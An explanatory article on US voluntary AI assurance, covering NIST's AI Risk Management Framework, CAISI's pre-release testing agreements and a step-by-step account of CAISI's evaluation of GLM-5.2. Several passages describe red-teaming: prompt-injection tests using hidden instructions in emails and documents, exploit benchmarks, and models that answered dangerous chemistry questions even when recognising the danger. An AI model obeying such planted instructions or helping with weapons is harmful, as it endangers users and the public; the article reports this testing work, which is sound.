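# NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and CISA in voluntary US frameworks for AI assurance

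## What AI assurance is, and how a voluntary framework differs from regulation

AI assurance means producing evidence, through testing, audit or review, that lets other people rely on a claim about an AI system. The claim may be narrow (a model refuses to help write malware) or broad (a company runs its safety programme as it says it does). The evidence is for people who cannot check the claim themselves, including customers, insurers, investors, governments and anyone a failure would hurt.

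Three federal bodies do most of the civilian work on AI assurance in the United States. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It publishes voluntary guidelines for companies, including the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of January 2023. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, tests advanced AI models by agreement with the companies that make them. Its tests focus on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, handles cybersecurity for civilian federal agencies and supports the operators of critical infrastructure. It can issue binding orders to those agencies but not to private companies.

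None of the three licenses AI.

### The words people use

Specialists do not agree on the vocabulary. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow a distinction from business accounting. An accountant who audits a firm checks its records against the facts, while one who gives assurance also examines how the firm produces those records, by talking to employees and watching its quality controls. In their usage, an AI audit mostly takes place after release and examines what the system does to find failures, while assurance continues throughout the system's life and aims to improve it.

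In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "audit" for nearly all of that. Their auditors would read governance records, interview staff and keep monitoring after the first report. The difference in terms matters little, because both groups want outsiders to examine the company as well as the model, and Kim and colleagues count audits as a major part of assurance.

Engineers and trade officials use an older term, conformity assessment. NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* defines it as demonstrating that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. It matters who does this. The maker is the "first party", the buyer is the "second party", and an independent body with no interest in the sale is the "third party". Government has a separate role where the requirements are regulatory.

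### One model, from guideline to certificate

Larkfield, an invented company, plans to release a model called Tern that is good at chemistry. It wants to claim publicly that Tern gives an amateur no real help in making a chemical weapon. How could anyone outside the company come to believe that?

Larkfield's safety team might start with a *guideline*, which offers advice on good practice and usually sets no pass mark. NIST has a relevant draft, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, open for public comment until February 22, 2027. ("SI" has been the federal government's term for AI since September 2026.) Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. The team reads the draft and designs an experiment but has not yet run it, so its only evidence is the design. In the experiment, one group of amateurs would plan a synthesis with Tern, another would use a search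 engine, and chemists would score both.

A *technical standard* is stricter, with requirements exact enough that two people checking the same product separately should reach the same verdict. Committees of companies, academics and officials usually write it by consensus. Suppose a committee had written one for uplift studies, fixing the number of amateurs and the largest acceptable gap between the two groups. Larkfield could then sign a supplier's declaration of conformity, a statement by the maker that its product meets the requirements. This would give outsiders a specific promise from a named company, which is worth more than a plan, though Larkfield would still be assessing its own product.

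An *evaluation* measures the model itself, and someone other than the developer can run it. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions and the first to come out of its partnership with CAISI, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The questions are realistic and have both innocent and harmful uses. The roughly 30 models tested were right about half the time, and the best ones about two thirds of the time. Even when a model recognised a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered. Scale kept the questions private because models learn tests that circulate widely, and their scores then mean little.

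If CAISI tested Tern this way, its score would be evidence from someone other than Larkfield. A low accuracy score would support Larkfield's claim, since a model that gets the chemistry wrong is of little use to someone trying to poison people. But the score would describe only the version of Tern that CAISI tested, on the day it was tested, and outsiders couldn't tell from it whether Larkfield will release that version.

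An *audit* is meant to find out. Brundage and colleagues describe a third party with deep access to non-public information, who verifies a developer's safety and security claims and judges its practices against relevant standards. Larkfield's auditor would compare the version that CAISI tested with the version awaiting release, interview the people who ran the uplift study, and look for omitted results. The auditor would then issue an opinion, which carries less weight the more the auditor had to take on trust.

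Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 matches the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. AAL-2 involves more inside access and less reliance on the company's word, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out material deception by the company, but they think neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. Even a good audit today may therefore miss deliberate deception by the company.

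The *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a Senate bill from Senators Hickenlooper and Capito, would define who counts as an external assessor. An assessor could not share an owner or employee with the developer, and would need to demonstrate financial independence from it and have expertise in the field. The financial condition is hard to meet if the company under audit pays the auditor's fee, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The bill also covers internal assurance, which a company's own staff carry out under a reporting structure that protects them from conflicts of interest.

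*Certification* reduces all this to a yes or no. The trade guide *Conformity Assessment Approaches* defines it as a third party's attestation that a product, process or person has met specified requirements. A hospital considering Tern can look for the certificate instead of reading the audit report. This model fits AI badly because Larkfield may alter Tern every week, whereas a kettle on sale is the same as the one the laboratory tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that findings lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them stop holding.

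In *accreditation*, an accreditation body examines a laboratory or certification firm and attests that it is competent to do particular tasks. This provides evidence about the people vouching for Tern, but not directly about Tern. NIST already runs such a scheme for laboratories, the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program. For auditors of frontier AI, accreditation was still a proposal in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues wanted the field to set up a programme and policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" above it, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. The Senate bill would have the commerce secretary study whether laboratories that NIST has already accredited could take on AI work. Without accreditation, the hospital has to judge for itself whether Larkfield's certifier is competent in chemistry.

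### What a regulator can do that a standards body cannot

Larkfield chose to take each of those steps. It could have ignored the guideline, turned CAISI's testers away, hired no auditor and still released Tern on the same day. A voluntary framework is a published or agreed set of practices that no law requires a company to follow. NIST can improve the practices and persuade companies to adopt them, but it can't force Larkfield to follow them.

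A regulator has stronger tools. It can make binding rules, so that Larkfield breaks the law if it skips the uplift study. If it has licensing power, it can keep Tern off the market until an official approves it. Its inspectors can demand documents and test the model whether or not Larkfield agrees. If Larkfield disobeys, the regulator can fine it or order it to withdraw the model. Regulators hold different mixes of these powers. The Food and Drug Administration approves new drugs before sale, while the Consumer Product Safety Commission mostly acts once a product is on sale. Proposals for a general-purpose AI regulator, one with power to make and enforce binding rules across sectors, also have to choose between approving models before release and acting afterward.

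The Trump administration has preferred voluntary frameworks to regulation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told an audience in May 2025 that "we're not going to regulate it" and promised to enhance voluntary models, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In June 2026, President Trump set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. He stated in the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. The weakness of a voluntary scheme is that companies can decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned Congress of gaps in coverage if major developers do so.

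The distinction between voluntary and binding is less clear in practice than in Larkfield's case. A buyer can write a voluntary standard into a contract, and the seller then owes the buyer compliance. Brundage and colleagues want governments to do this when they buy AI. The government can also act in a particular case without an AI regulator. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. But the United States has no standing federal system under which every developer knows in advance what it must do before a release.

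### Executive orders and statutes

Much of recent federal AI policy rests on executive orders, which are signed instructions from the president to executive branch agencies. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. A statute is a law that Congress passes with the president's signature or over a veto, and undoing it normally takes another statute.

An executive order and a statute differ in what they can do as well as in how long they last. A president can tell NIST what to work on, but only Congress can give NIST a new power to fine Larkfield. Congress also has to provide the money, and the June 2026 order applies only as far as existing law and appropriations allow.

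President Biden's main order on AI, EO 14110, lasted less than fifteen months. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, is still in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*) and supplies the federal definition of AI. Congress also used the act to direct NIST to write the AI RMF, so the framework never depended on a president's order. CAISI had a less secure start because its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, grew out of EO 14110. The institute survived the order's revocation, but the commerce secretary could then rename it and change its direction with an announcement.

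The main dates are these:

- **October 30, 2023.** Biden signs EO 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The administration then establishes the AI Safety Institute within NIST.
- **August 29, 2024.** The institute announces agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release, in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024).
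- **January 20, 2025.** Trump revokes EO 14110 on his first day back in office.
- **June 2025.** Lutnick turns the institute into CAISI and keeps it inside NIST, as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.
- **July 2025.** Trump releases his AI Action Plan. It called for "examining and removing onerous regulations", in the summary that the White House gave in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
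- **June 2, 2026.** Trump signs EO 14409, which sets up voluntary testing of powerful models before release.
- **September 29, 2026.** Trump signs EO 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), and makes "Super Intelligence" the government's term for AI.
- **October 2026.** CAISI now has the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

### "Super Intelligence" in official titles

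The last two entries can badly mislead a newcomer. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds, as Giella explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). In federal documents, however, "Super Intelligence", or SI, means AI in general. Trump's order renames the technology but keeps its legal definition, as Stanciuc notes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). That definition, from the 2021 statute, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so it includes spam filters.

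Trump's order could change the wording of federal websites, letters and reports at once, but existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Trump needs Congress to change the statutory definition, and he gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a proposal.

CAISSI is the new name for CAISI. NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's main point of contact for testing and research on "commercial AI systems", and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* has the same sentence with "SI" in place of "AI". NIST's draft on "SI-driven uplift" is therefore about measuring AI models of the kind that companies already sell. Agencies have not finished switching from "AI" to "SI". In December 2026 Giella found both terms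 on a single State Department page, and NIST's page for CAISSI still lists a "CAISI Assessment" of a Chinese model among its news.

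## NIST: standards, guidelines and measurement

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and gave it its present name in 1988. The founding act, much amended, still sets out what the agency may do. *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024), a section of the U.S. Code, lists thirteen functions, including keeping the national standards of measurement, helping industry develop measurement methods and advising government on technical problems. None of them gives NIST the power to make rules for companies or punish them.

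Two of NIST's functions, both dating from 1996, matter a good deal for AI assurance. NIST coordinates federal agencies' use of private-sector standards, preferring those written by consensus organisations. It also coordinates conformity assessment across federal, state and local government so that agencies don't duplicate requirements for the same product. The 1996 law told agencies to use consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. If the Department of Veterans Affairs wants a standard for the AI it buys, it should first look for one that a private committee has already written.

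In 2014 Congress added cybersecurity to NIST's work, directing it to support voluntary, industry-led standards for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. The law bars NIST from requiring a specific solution or product, or telling anyone to design technology in a particular way. Federal, state, tribal and local agencies may not use the information that companies give NIST for this purpose to regulate those companies. Companies therefore risk less by telling NIST about their weaknesses, although any reporting duties under other laws still apply.

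NIST's AI duties in the U.S. Code come from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Congress told NIST to support standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI, including ways to test training data for bias, and allowed it to work on benchmarks and auditing mechanisms. It also gave NIST two years from January 1, 2021 to work with companies and other agencies on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The framework had to define terms such as safety, explainability, fairness and bias, include case studies, and offer methods for developing trustworthy systems, assessing them and reducing their risks. NIST could not use it to make anyone buy specific technology products. In 2022 Congress let NIST set up testbeds to study how AI systems fail or come under attack.

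Congress protected information shared with NIST for cybersecurity work, but the AI provisions contain no similar protection. A developer that shares test results with NIST is covered only if the work also counts as protecting critical infrastructure from cyber risks. Otherwise, it would need to find protection in other laws or in its own agreement with NIST.

### Which NIST documents bind anyone

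A few of NIST's standards are compulsory, but only for federal agencies. The commerce secretary can make NIST's information security standards binding on agencies by issuing them as Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS). One of these, FIPS 200, sets minimum security requirements, which agencies must meet by choosing protective measures from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. The requirements cover agencies' AI systems as well as their other systems, except national security systems, which follow separate rules. A private company has to meet the FIPS 200 requirements only if a government contract requires it.

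NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, now in version 2.0, is a general guide to managing cyber risk. Goodwin's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) calls it "voluntary for most organizations". The exceptions include federal agencies, which President Trump ordered in 2017 to use it.

No statute requires federal agencies to use the AI RMF, although Representative Ted Lieu's House bill, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026), would do so. Companies have no general duty to use it either, but Fryc notes in *Incentives or Obligations?* that some state legislatures now point them towards it. The law firm Akin Gump expected from the start that the framework would help determine whether a company had acted reasonably.

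### The AI RMF at work in a hospital

The first part of the AI RMF, now in version 1.0, explains what NIST means by risk and by a trustworthy system, which should be valid and reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable, protective of privacy and fair. The second part, the core, lists 72 outcomes under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each outcome briefly describes something an organisation should have in place, such as a written account of who is responsible for what. NIST lets users decide how to achieve the outcomes, and a companion Playbook suggests methods.

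Aldergate, an invented hospital with a crowded emergency department, wants to buy an AI assistant that reads a nurse's notes and a patient's vital signs and suggests how urgently the patient needs a doctor. The danger is that the assistant rates someone having a heart attack as a case that can wait.

**Govern** concerns the hospital as a whole more than any one product. Aldergate makes its chief medical officer answerable for the assistant and gives a small committee the authority to stop it. The committee decides that a nurse who disagrees with a suggestion should follow her own judgement and note the disagreement. The committee also adds the assistant to an inventory of the hospital's AI systems and plans for what to do if the vendor goes bankrupt or withdraws the product. These steps produce a written policy, an inventory entry and a list of named people.

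In **Map**, the team studies the setting before testing anything. It writes down that the assistant is for adults who walk in, not for children or patients who arrive by ambulance. It lists who could be harmful affected, how badly and how often. It asks the vendor about the training data and learns that nearly all of it came from patients who spoke English. NIST supplies no figure for acceptable risk, so the team has to set its own limit. It decides that the assistant must not under-rate urgent patients more often than the nurses do now, in any large group of patients. The team records the assistant's purpose and limits, the possible harms and a first decision on whether to go ahead.

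In **Measure**, Aldergate collects evidence. NIST recommends involving people who did not build the system, so the hospital's statisticians, not the vendor, run the trial. For two months the assistant rates every walk-in adult, but the nurses never see its ratings. Suppose 900 of these patients turn out to need urgent treatment, and the nurses under-rated 63 of them and the assistant 45. Among the 100 urgent patients who spoke through an interpreter, however, the assistant under-rated 14 and the nurses 8. The gap could be chance in so small a group, but the statisticians still report it, along with their method and a list of risks they could not measure, such as whether nurses will pay less attention after a year of good suggestions.

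**Manage** means deciding what to do about the identified risks. Aldergate could reject the assistant, use it everywhere or restrict it. It turns the assistant on for most patients but keeps it off for those who need an interpreter until Aldergate has more data. The chief medical officer signs a memo accepting the remaining risks. The team sets up a monthly check of under-rated patients, an incident log and a rule for when to switch the system off.

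The hospital has to revisit the four functions rather than complete them once in sequence. If the vendor ships a new version in the spring, the trial results apply to software that Aldergate no longer runs, and the team has to go back to Map and Measure.

The records are most useful when something goes wrong. An investigator looking into a patient's death could use them to find out whether the hospital knew of the risk, what it had tested and who had accepted the result. But Aldergate wrote the records itself, and no one at NIST reads them or checks that the trial took place. A patient or an insurer who wants to rely on them still needs an outside check, such as an audit.

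### Profiles for particular technologies and settings

Outcomes written for every kind of AI can be too general to help a nurse or a security engineer, so NIST offers profiles, which are versions of the framework for particular uses. Lieu's August 2025 amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives defined a profile as an implementation of the framework's functions and categories for a specific setting or application, based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources.

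The generative AI profile covers systems that produce text, images and other content. President Biden's October 2023 executive order called for it. A public working group helped draft it, according to NIST's *Develop a companion resource to the AI Risk Management Framework*, and NIST published the final version in July 2024. The profile describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests more than 200 actions, each linked to an outcome in the main framework.

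One of the twelve is confabulation, in which a system confidently states something false. If Aldergate's assistant also wrote a summary of each patient's notes, the team could check the summaries under Measure for symptoms that nobody had reported. Another risk concerns how people and AI systems work together, including people's tendency to trust a machine too much. Aldergate's statisticians had already listed this tendency as something they couldn't measure. The profile supports their concern but doesn't provide a way to measure it.

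The Cyber AI Profile adapts the Cybersecurity Framework, not the AI RMF. The Cybersecurity Framework has six functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover), and the profile adds three focus areas that cut across them. NIST (2025) calls these Secure (securing AI system components), Defend (conducting AI-enabled cyber defence) and Thwart (thwarting AI-enabled cyberattacks).

A hospital could need all three. The legal blog Inside Privacy gives examples from the draft. Under Secure, an organisation gives each AI system its own identity and credentials and restricts the code that an AI agent can run, so that an attacker who takes over an AI triage assistant can't move through the hospital's network. Under Defend, its security staff use AI to spot unusual activity faster than people could. Under Thwart, it prepares for attackers who use AI, for instance by training staff to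 expect password requests in a deepfake of a senior doctor's voice.

The profile also ranks outcomes within each focus area as high, moderate or foundational priority, which is useful to a small organisation that can't do everything. But the draft contains no specific instructions for reaching an outcome and refers readers to technical papers and other guidance instead.

NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) is a preliminary draft, a stage before the usual initial public draft. NIST released it on December 16, 2025 and held a workshop on January 14, 2026. It took comments for 45 days, until January 30, and planned to consider them before issuing the initial public draft, as Farmer and Abutouq explain in *Cyber AI Profiles*. A company that bases its security programme on the preliminary text may have to revise that programme.

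NIST has two related projects. One is a concept note for an AI RMF profile on critical infrastructure, listed on NIST's AI topic page. The other is a set of overlays that adapt the security measures in Special Publication 800-53 to AI systems. The overlays are closer to a checklist than either profile because they start from particular security measures. They could also matter more to federal agencies, which must already choose their measures from SP 800-53.

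### How NIST drafts by public comment

NIST wrote the AI RMF in public over 18 months. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. NIST began with a formal request for information on July 29, 2021 and held a three-day workshop that October. It put what it had learned into its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) and asked for comments. NIST released the initial draft, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), in March 2022, a second draft that summer and the finished framework in January 2023.

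NIST changed the text in response to the comments. In the second draft, it clarified the outcomes, said more about who the framework was for and explained how the risks of AI differ from those of ordinary software, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft*. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared that draft with its own earlier advice and found that NIST had included several of its points. NIST had defined risk more fully, moved Govern ahead of the other three functions and explained that they depend on it. Because of that dependence, Aldergate's example begins with naming someone responsible rather than with a test.

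NIST did not make every change CSET wanted. CSET objected to pairing terms, arguing that a pair implies a special link between two qualities and plays down the tensions among the rest, but the final framework still has pairs such as "secure and resilient". CSET also complained that the draft ignored AI's harm to the environment, and the final version includes an outcome on the environmental impact of training and running models. Others may have asked for this too, but readers can trace the argument because NIST published the feedback it received.

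This openness has drawbacks. The process took eighteen months, a long time in AI, and ChatGPT came out between the second draft and the final version, which is partly why a separate generative AI profile became necessary. NIST is willing to listen to everyone, but a large company with a policy department can find the time to write comments more easily than a patients' group can.

On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft report on adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers make AI systems misbehave. The draft classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they happen. This edition concentrates on AI agents. NIST is taking comments until December 18. A common vocabulary helps testers and developers agree on what an attack is, which they must do before they can agree on whether a system resists it.

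### The draft of version 2.0

On December 9, NIST (2026) released a draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for public comment, to succeed AI RMF 1.0. The new name follows the government's switch from "AI" to "SI". The draft keeps the four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, so an organisation that has arranged its records under them, as Aldergate did, will not have to start again.

Part of the revision stems from an instruction in President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST notes this instruction above the framework's *Executive Summary* on its website. The clearest target is the third category under Govern in version 1.0, which covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. It is less certain what will happen to the material on environmental impact, since a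 model's use of electricity and water is a concern regardless of one's views on the climate. The references to misinformation are mainly in the generative AI profile.

NIST has less freedom over bias. Congress required the framework to define fairness and bias, among other qualities, and the Action Plan cannot repeal a statute. Aldergate's finding about patients with interpreters came from comparing error rates between groups. NIST could delete every mention of equity and still recommend that comparison. Without that recommendation, hospitals that rely on the framework would be more likely to miss a fault in the product.

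The Action Plan also shows how much a president can influence a framework that Congress requires by law. Although the administration can't abolish NIST's duty to maintain a framework, it can direct much of the content. A company that adopted version 1.0 partly because it seemed politically neutral may reconsider that decision.

### A process with no pass mark

A fair criticism of the AI RMF is that it sets out a process without defining what result is good enough. A second hospital could buy the same assistant, run the same trial and decide that under-rating one urgent patient in five is acceptable because the queue will move faster. If it wrote that decision down and had an executive sign it, its file could look as complete as Aldergate's. Both hospitals could announce that they follow the AI RMF, but that would not help a patient choose between them.

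NIST chose this design so that the framework could apply broadly. In its roadmap, NIST describes the framework as voluntary, not tied to any sector or use of AI, and flexible enough for organisations of all sizes. A single pass mark would have to suit both an emergency department and a film recommendation service, where errors do far less harm. NIST also says that the framework does not prescribe risk tolerance, because the acceptable level depends on the use and on the laws and norms around it. NIST says an organisation facing unacceptable risks should stop development or deployment until it can manage them, but the organisation decides which risks are unacceptable.

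This is a good answer for the general framework but a weaker one for profiles, which are meant for particular uses. A profile for emergency triage could suggest a maximum rate of patients whose urgency is rated too low, without covering films. The law would probably allow this. Congress barred NIST from requiring specific products in the AI framework, but nothing in that section stops it from publishing a suggested threshold.

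Measurement is more likely to be what holds NIST back. The AI RMF acknowledges that experts lack agreed and reliable ways to measure many AI risks. Triage is an easy case because doctors eventually find out who was ill. For a general-purpose chatbot, someone would have to decide how many confabulations per thousand answers to allow, on which questions, and who determines what counts as one. A limit published too early would push companies to do well on a poor test.

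ISO/IEC 42001, the main international alternative, has the same problem. A company can be certified to it, but not to the AI RMF. The certificate attests that the company has a sound system for managing AI, but the standard sets no limit on how often a product may fail, so the second hospital might also qualify.

The objection therefore succeeds against one use of the framework, as a credential. An outsider can do little with the statement "We follow the AI RMF." A specific result, such as "Our assistant under-rated 45 of 900 urgent patients," is more useful. A hospital that works through the Measure function honestly will have that figure, though it can choose whether to publish it.

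### Testing models on data that developers have not seen

NIST also measures AI systems itself. In July 2026 it announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in select areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). This is closer to NIST's original work of measurement than the AI RMF is, because it produces scores rather than advice.

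Scale AI kept its chemistry questions private so that models could not learn them, and test data that only NIST holds gives NIST the same protection. It also stops developers from deliberately training on the questions to raise their scores. NIST has long tested face recognition software this way. Developers submit their programs, and NIST runs them on photographs the developers have never seen and publishes the results.

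NIST can run a submitted face recognition program on its own computers, but many leading language models run only on their developers' servers. A tester has to send the questions to those servers, so each test exposes some of the test data to the developer. The tester therefore needs either a promise that the developer will not keep or train on the data, or a steady supply of new questions.

Keeping test data secret also makes the tester's work harder to check. Outside researchers regularly find wrong answers and ambiguous questions in public benchmarks, but they can't do that for a test they have never seen. They have to trust that NIST chose sensible questions and marked them correctly. A tester can reduce the problem by publishing its methods, sample questions and any questions it no longer uses.

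A good platform of this kind would help a buyer such as Aldergate, because every vendor would face the same test instead of choosing its own. But Aldergate would still have to run its own trial, because a general score for medical reasoning would not have revealed the problem with interpreters, which depended on one hospital's patients.

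## CAISI: testing advanced models by agreement

CAISI is the part of NIST that tests the most capable AI models, often before their public release. A leading American model usually runs only on its developer's servers, so CAISI needs the developer's consent to test it properly. CAISI can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download their weights (the learned numbers that make a model work). This difference in access helps explain which results CAISI publishes.

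### Who sets CAISI's tasks

Commerce Secretary Lutnick created CAISI by reorganising the AI Safety Institute, and NIST's account of the change mentions no statute. A later secretary may therefore be able to close the centre just as easily. NIST's legal authority to work on AI benchmarks gives CAISI's testing some legal basis, but NIST could do that work without a separate centre.

Many of CAISI's tasks come from President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. In it, he directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish its evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI must also assess what American and adversary systems can do, how widely people use foreign ones, and who is ahead internationally. It looks for security flaws and foreign influence that could come with using an adversary's AI.

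The AI Safety Institute's job was to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced systems. CAISI is also supposed to assess whether the United States is ahead of other countries in AI. The two jobs overlap because both require measuring a model's hacking skills. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, CAISI kept testing models, although observers had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI.

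### What the companies have agreed to

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements, known as memoranda of understanding, in August 2024. The agreements covered access to major new models and joint research on measuring and reducing risks. NIST announced at the time that the institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

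CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Action Plan and Lutnick's directives. On May 5, 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing", so five large developers then had agreements with CAISI.

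Under these agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after release. The later tests are useful because developers keep changing their models and users discover tricks that no tester thought of.

Developers also often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, or none. Safeguards include the refusals a model learned in training and separate software that blocks dangerous questions or answers. Both make it harder to measure what the model can do. If a model refuses to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), the tester can't tell whether it could have written one. This matters because someone who stole the model's weights, or found a way around its refusals, could use its full ability.

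The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where officials can use questions that would themselves reveal secrets about weapons or cyberattacks. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased.

NIST's announcements mention no power to delay or block a release, and no duty on anyone to publish the results. CAISI would have a veto only if a company promised it one. Otherwise, Larkfield could release Tern even after a warning from CAISI, unless another part of the government stepped in. NIST hopes for "voluntary product improvements", and industry seems content with that. In Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, praised CAISI as the right place to convene companies "on a voluntary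 basis".

CAISI has more leverage where the government is the customer, because a vendor that does badly in an evaluation could lose a sale. Under a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, CAISI is to help evaluate AI during procurement for a service called USAi.

### The TRAINS taskforce

NIST is a measurement agency and doesn't employ many people who know how to build a nuclear weapon or break into a power grid. For that knowledge, CAISI convenes experts from several agencies in the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. NIST says evaluators from across government may take part in the tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

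This arrangement helps with a common difficulty in testing, which is that an AI specialist may not know whether a model's long, confident answer about a pathogen is right, or whether it contains anything that isn't in a textbook. A government biologist is more likely to know, and may also have clearance to compare the answer with classified material.

TRAINS advises and takes part in tests but has no authority over the companies. Federal agencies also work together on testing outside TRAINS, through the separate, NSA-led benchmarking of models' cyber capabilities that EO 14409 set up in June 2026.

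### One evaluation, step by step

CAISI's tests of unreleased American models are mostly private, so its reports on Chinese models show its methods best. One of the fullest is *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 with open weights on June 16, 2026, and CAISI finished its report about three weeks later.

**Access.** CAISI downloaded the weights of Z.ai's model from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It chose a compressed version because Z.ai seems to run that version for customers. To check the set-up, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's results on two tests, one of science questions and one of competition mathematics. It used the American models through their developers' online services.

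CAISI measured GLM-5.2's ability in cyberattacks, software engineering, science and mathematics. It then tested security by checking what the model would refuse to do for an attacker seeking to cause harm. It also tried to hijack the model and turn it against its own user, using malicious instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents.

The main cyber test was ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It covers 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can within 300 messages. It earns points for reaching any of 16 milestones, which range from causing a crash to running any code the attacker likes.

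For software engineering, CAISI used a well-known public test and a private one of its own, PortBench. In PortBench, the model rewrites a program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works.

**Comparison models.** CAISI set GLM-5.2 beside two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the ability tests the American models ran without the separate blocking software that protects the public versions, though they kept the refusals they had learned in training. These are some of the scores from July 2026, in per cent:

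| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

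The four models have similar scores in the last two rows because those tests have become too easy to separate them. The gap is much wider on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored about half as well as Mythos Preview. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but on PortBench CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai's model may have seen material like the public tests in training, or PortBench may require skills that the public tests don't measure, but it isn't possible to tell which from the scores alone.

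**Combining the scores.** CAISI turns the separate results into one number with a method from school testing, item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability *a* and a task has difficulty *d*, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(a − d), where a is the model's ability and d is the task's difficulty, so the ratio between two models' odds is the same on every task. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales them so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten.

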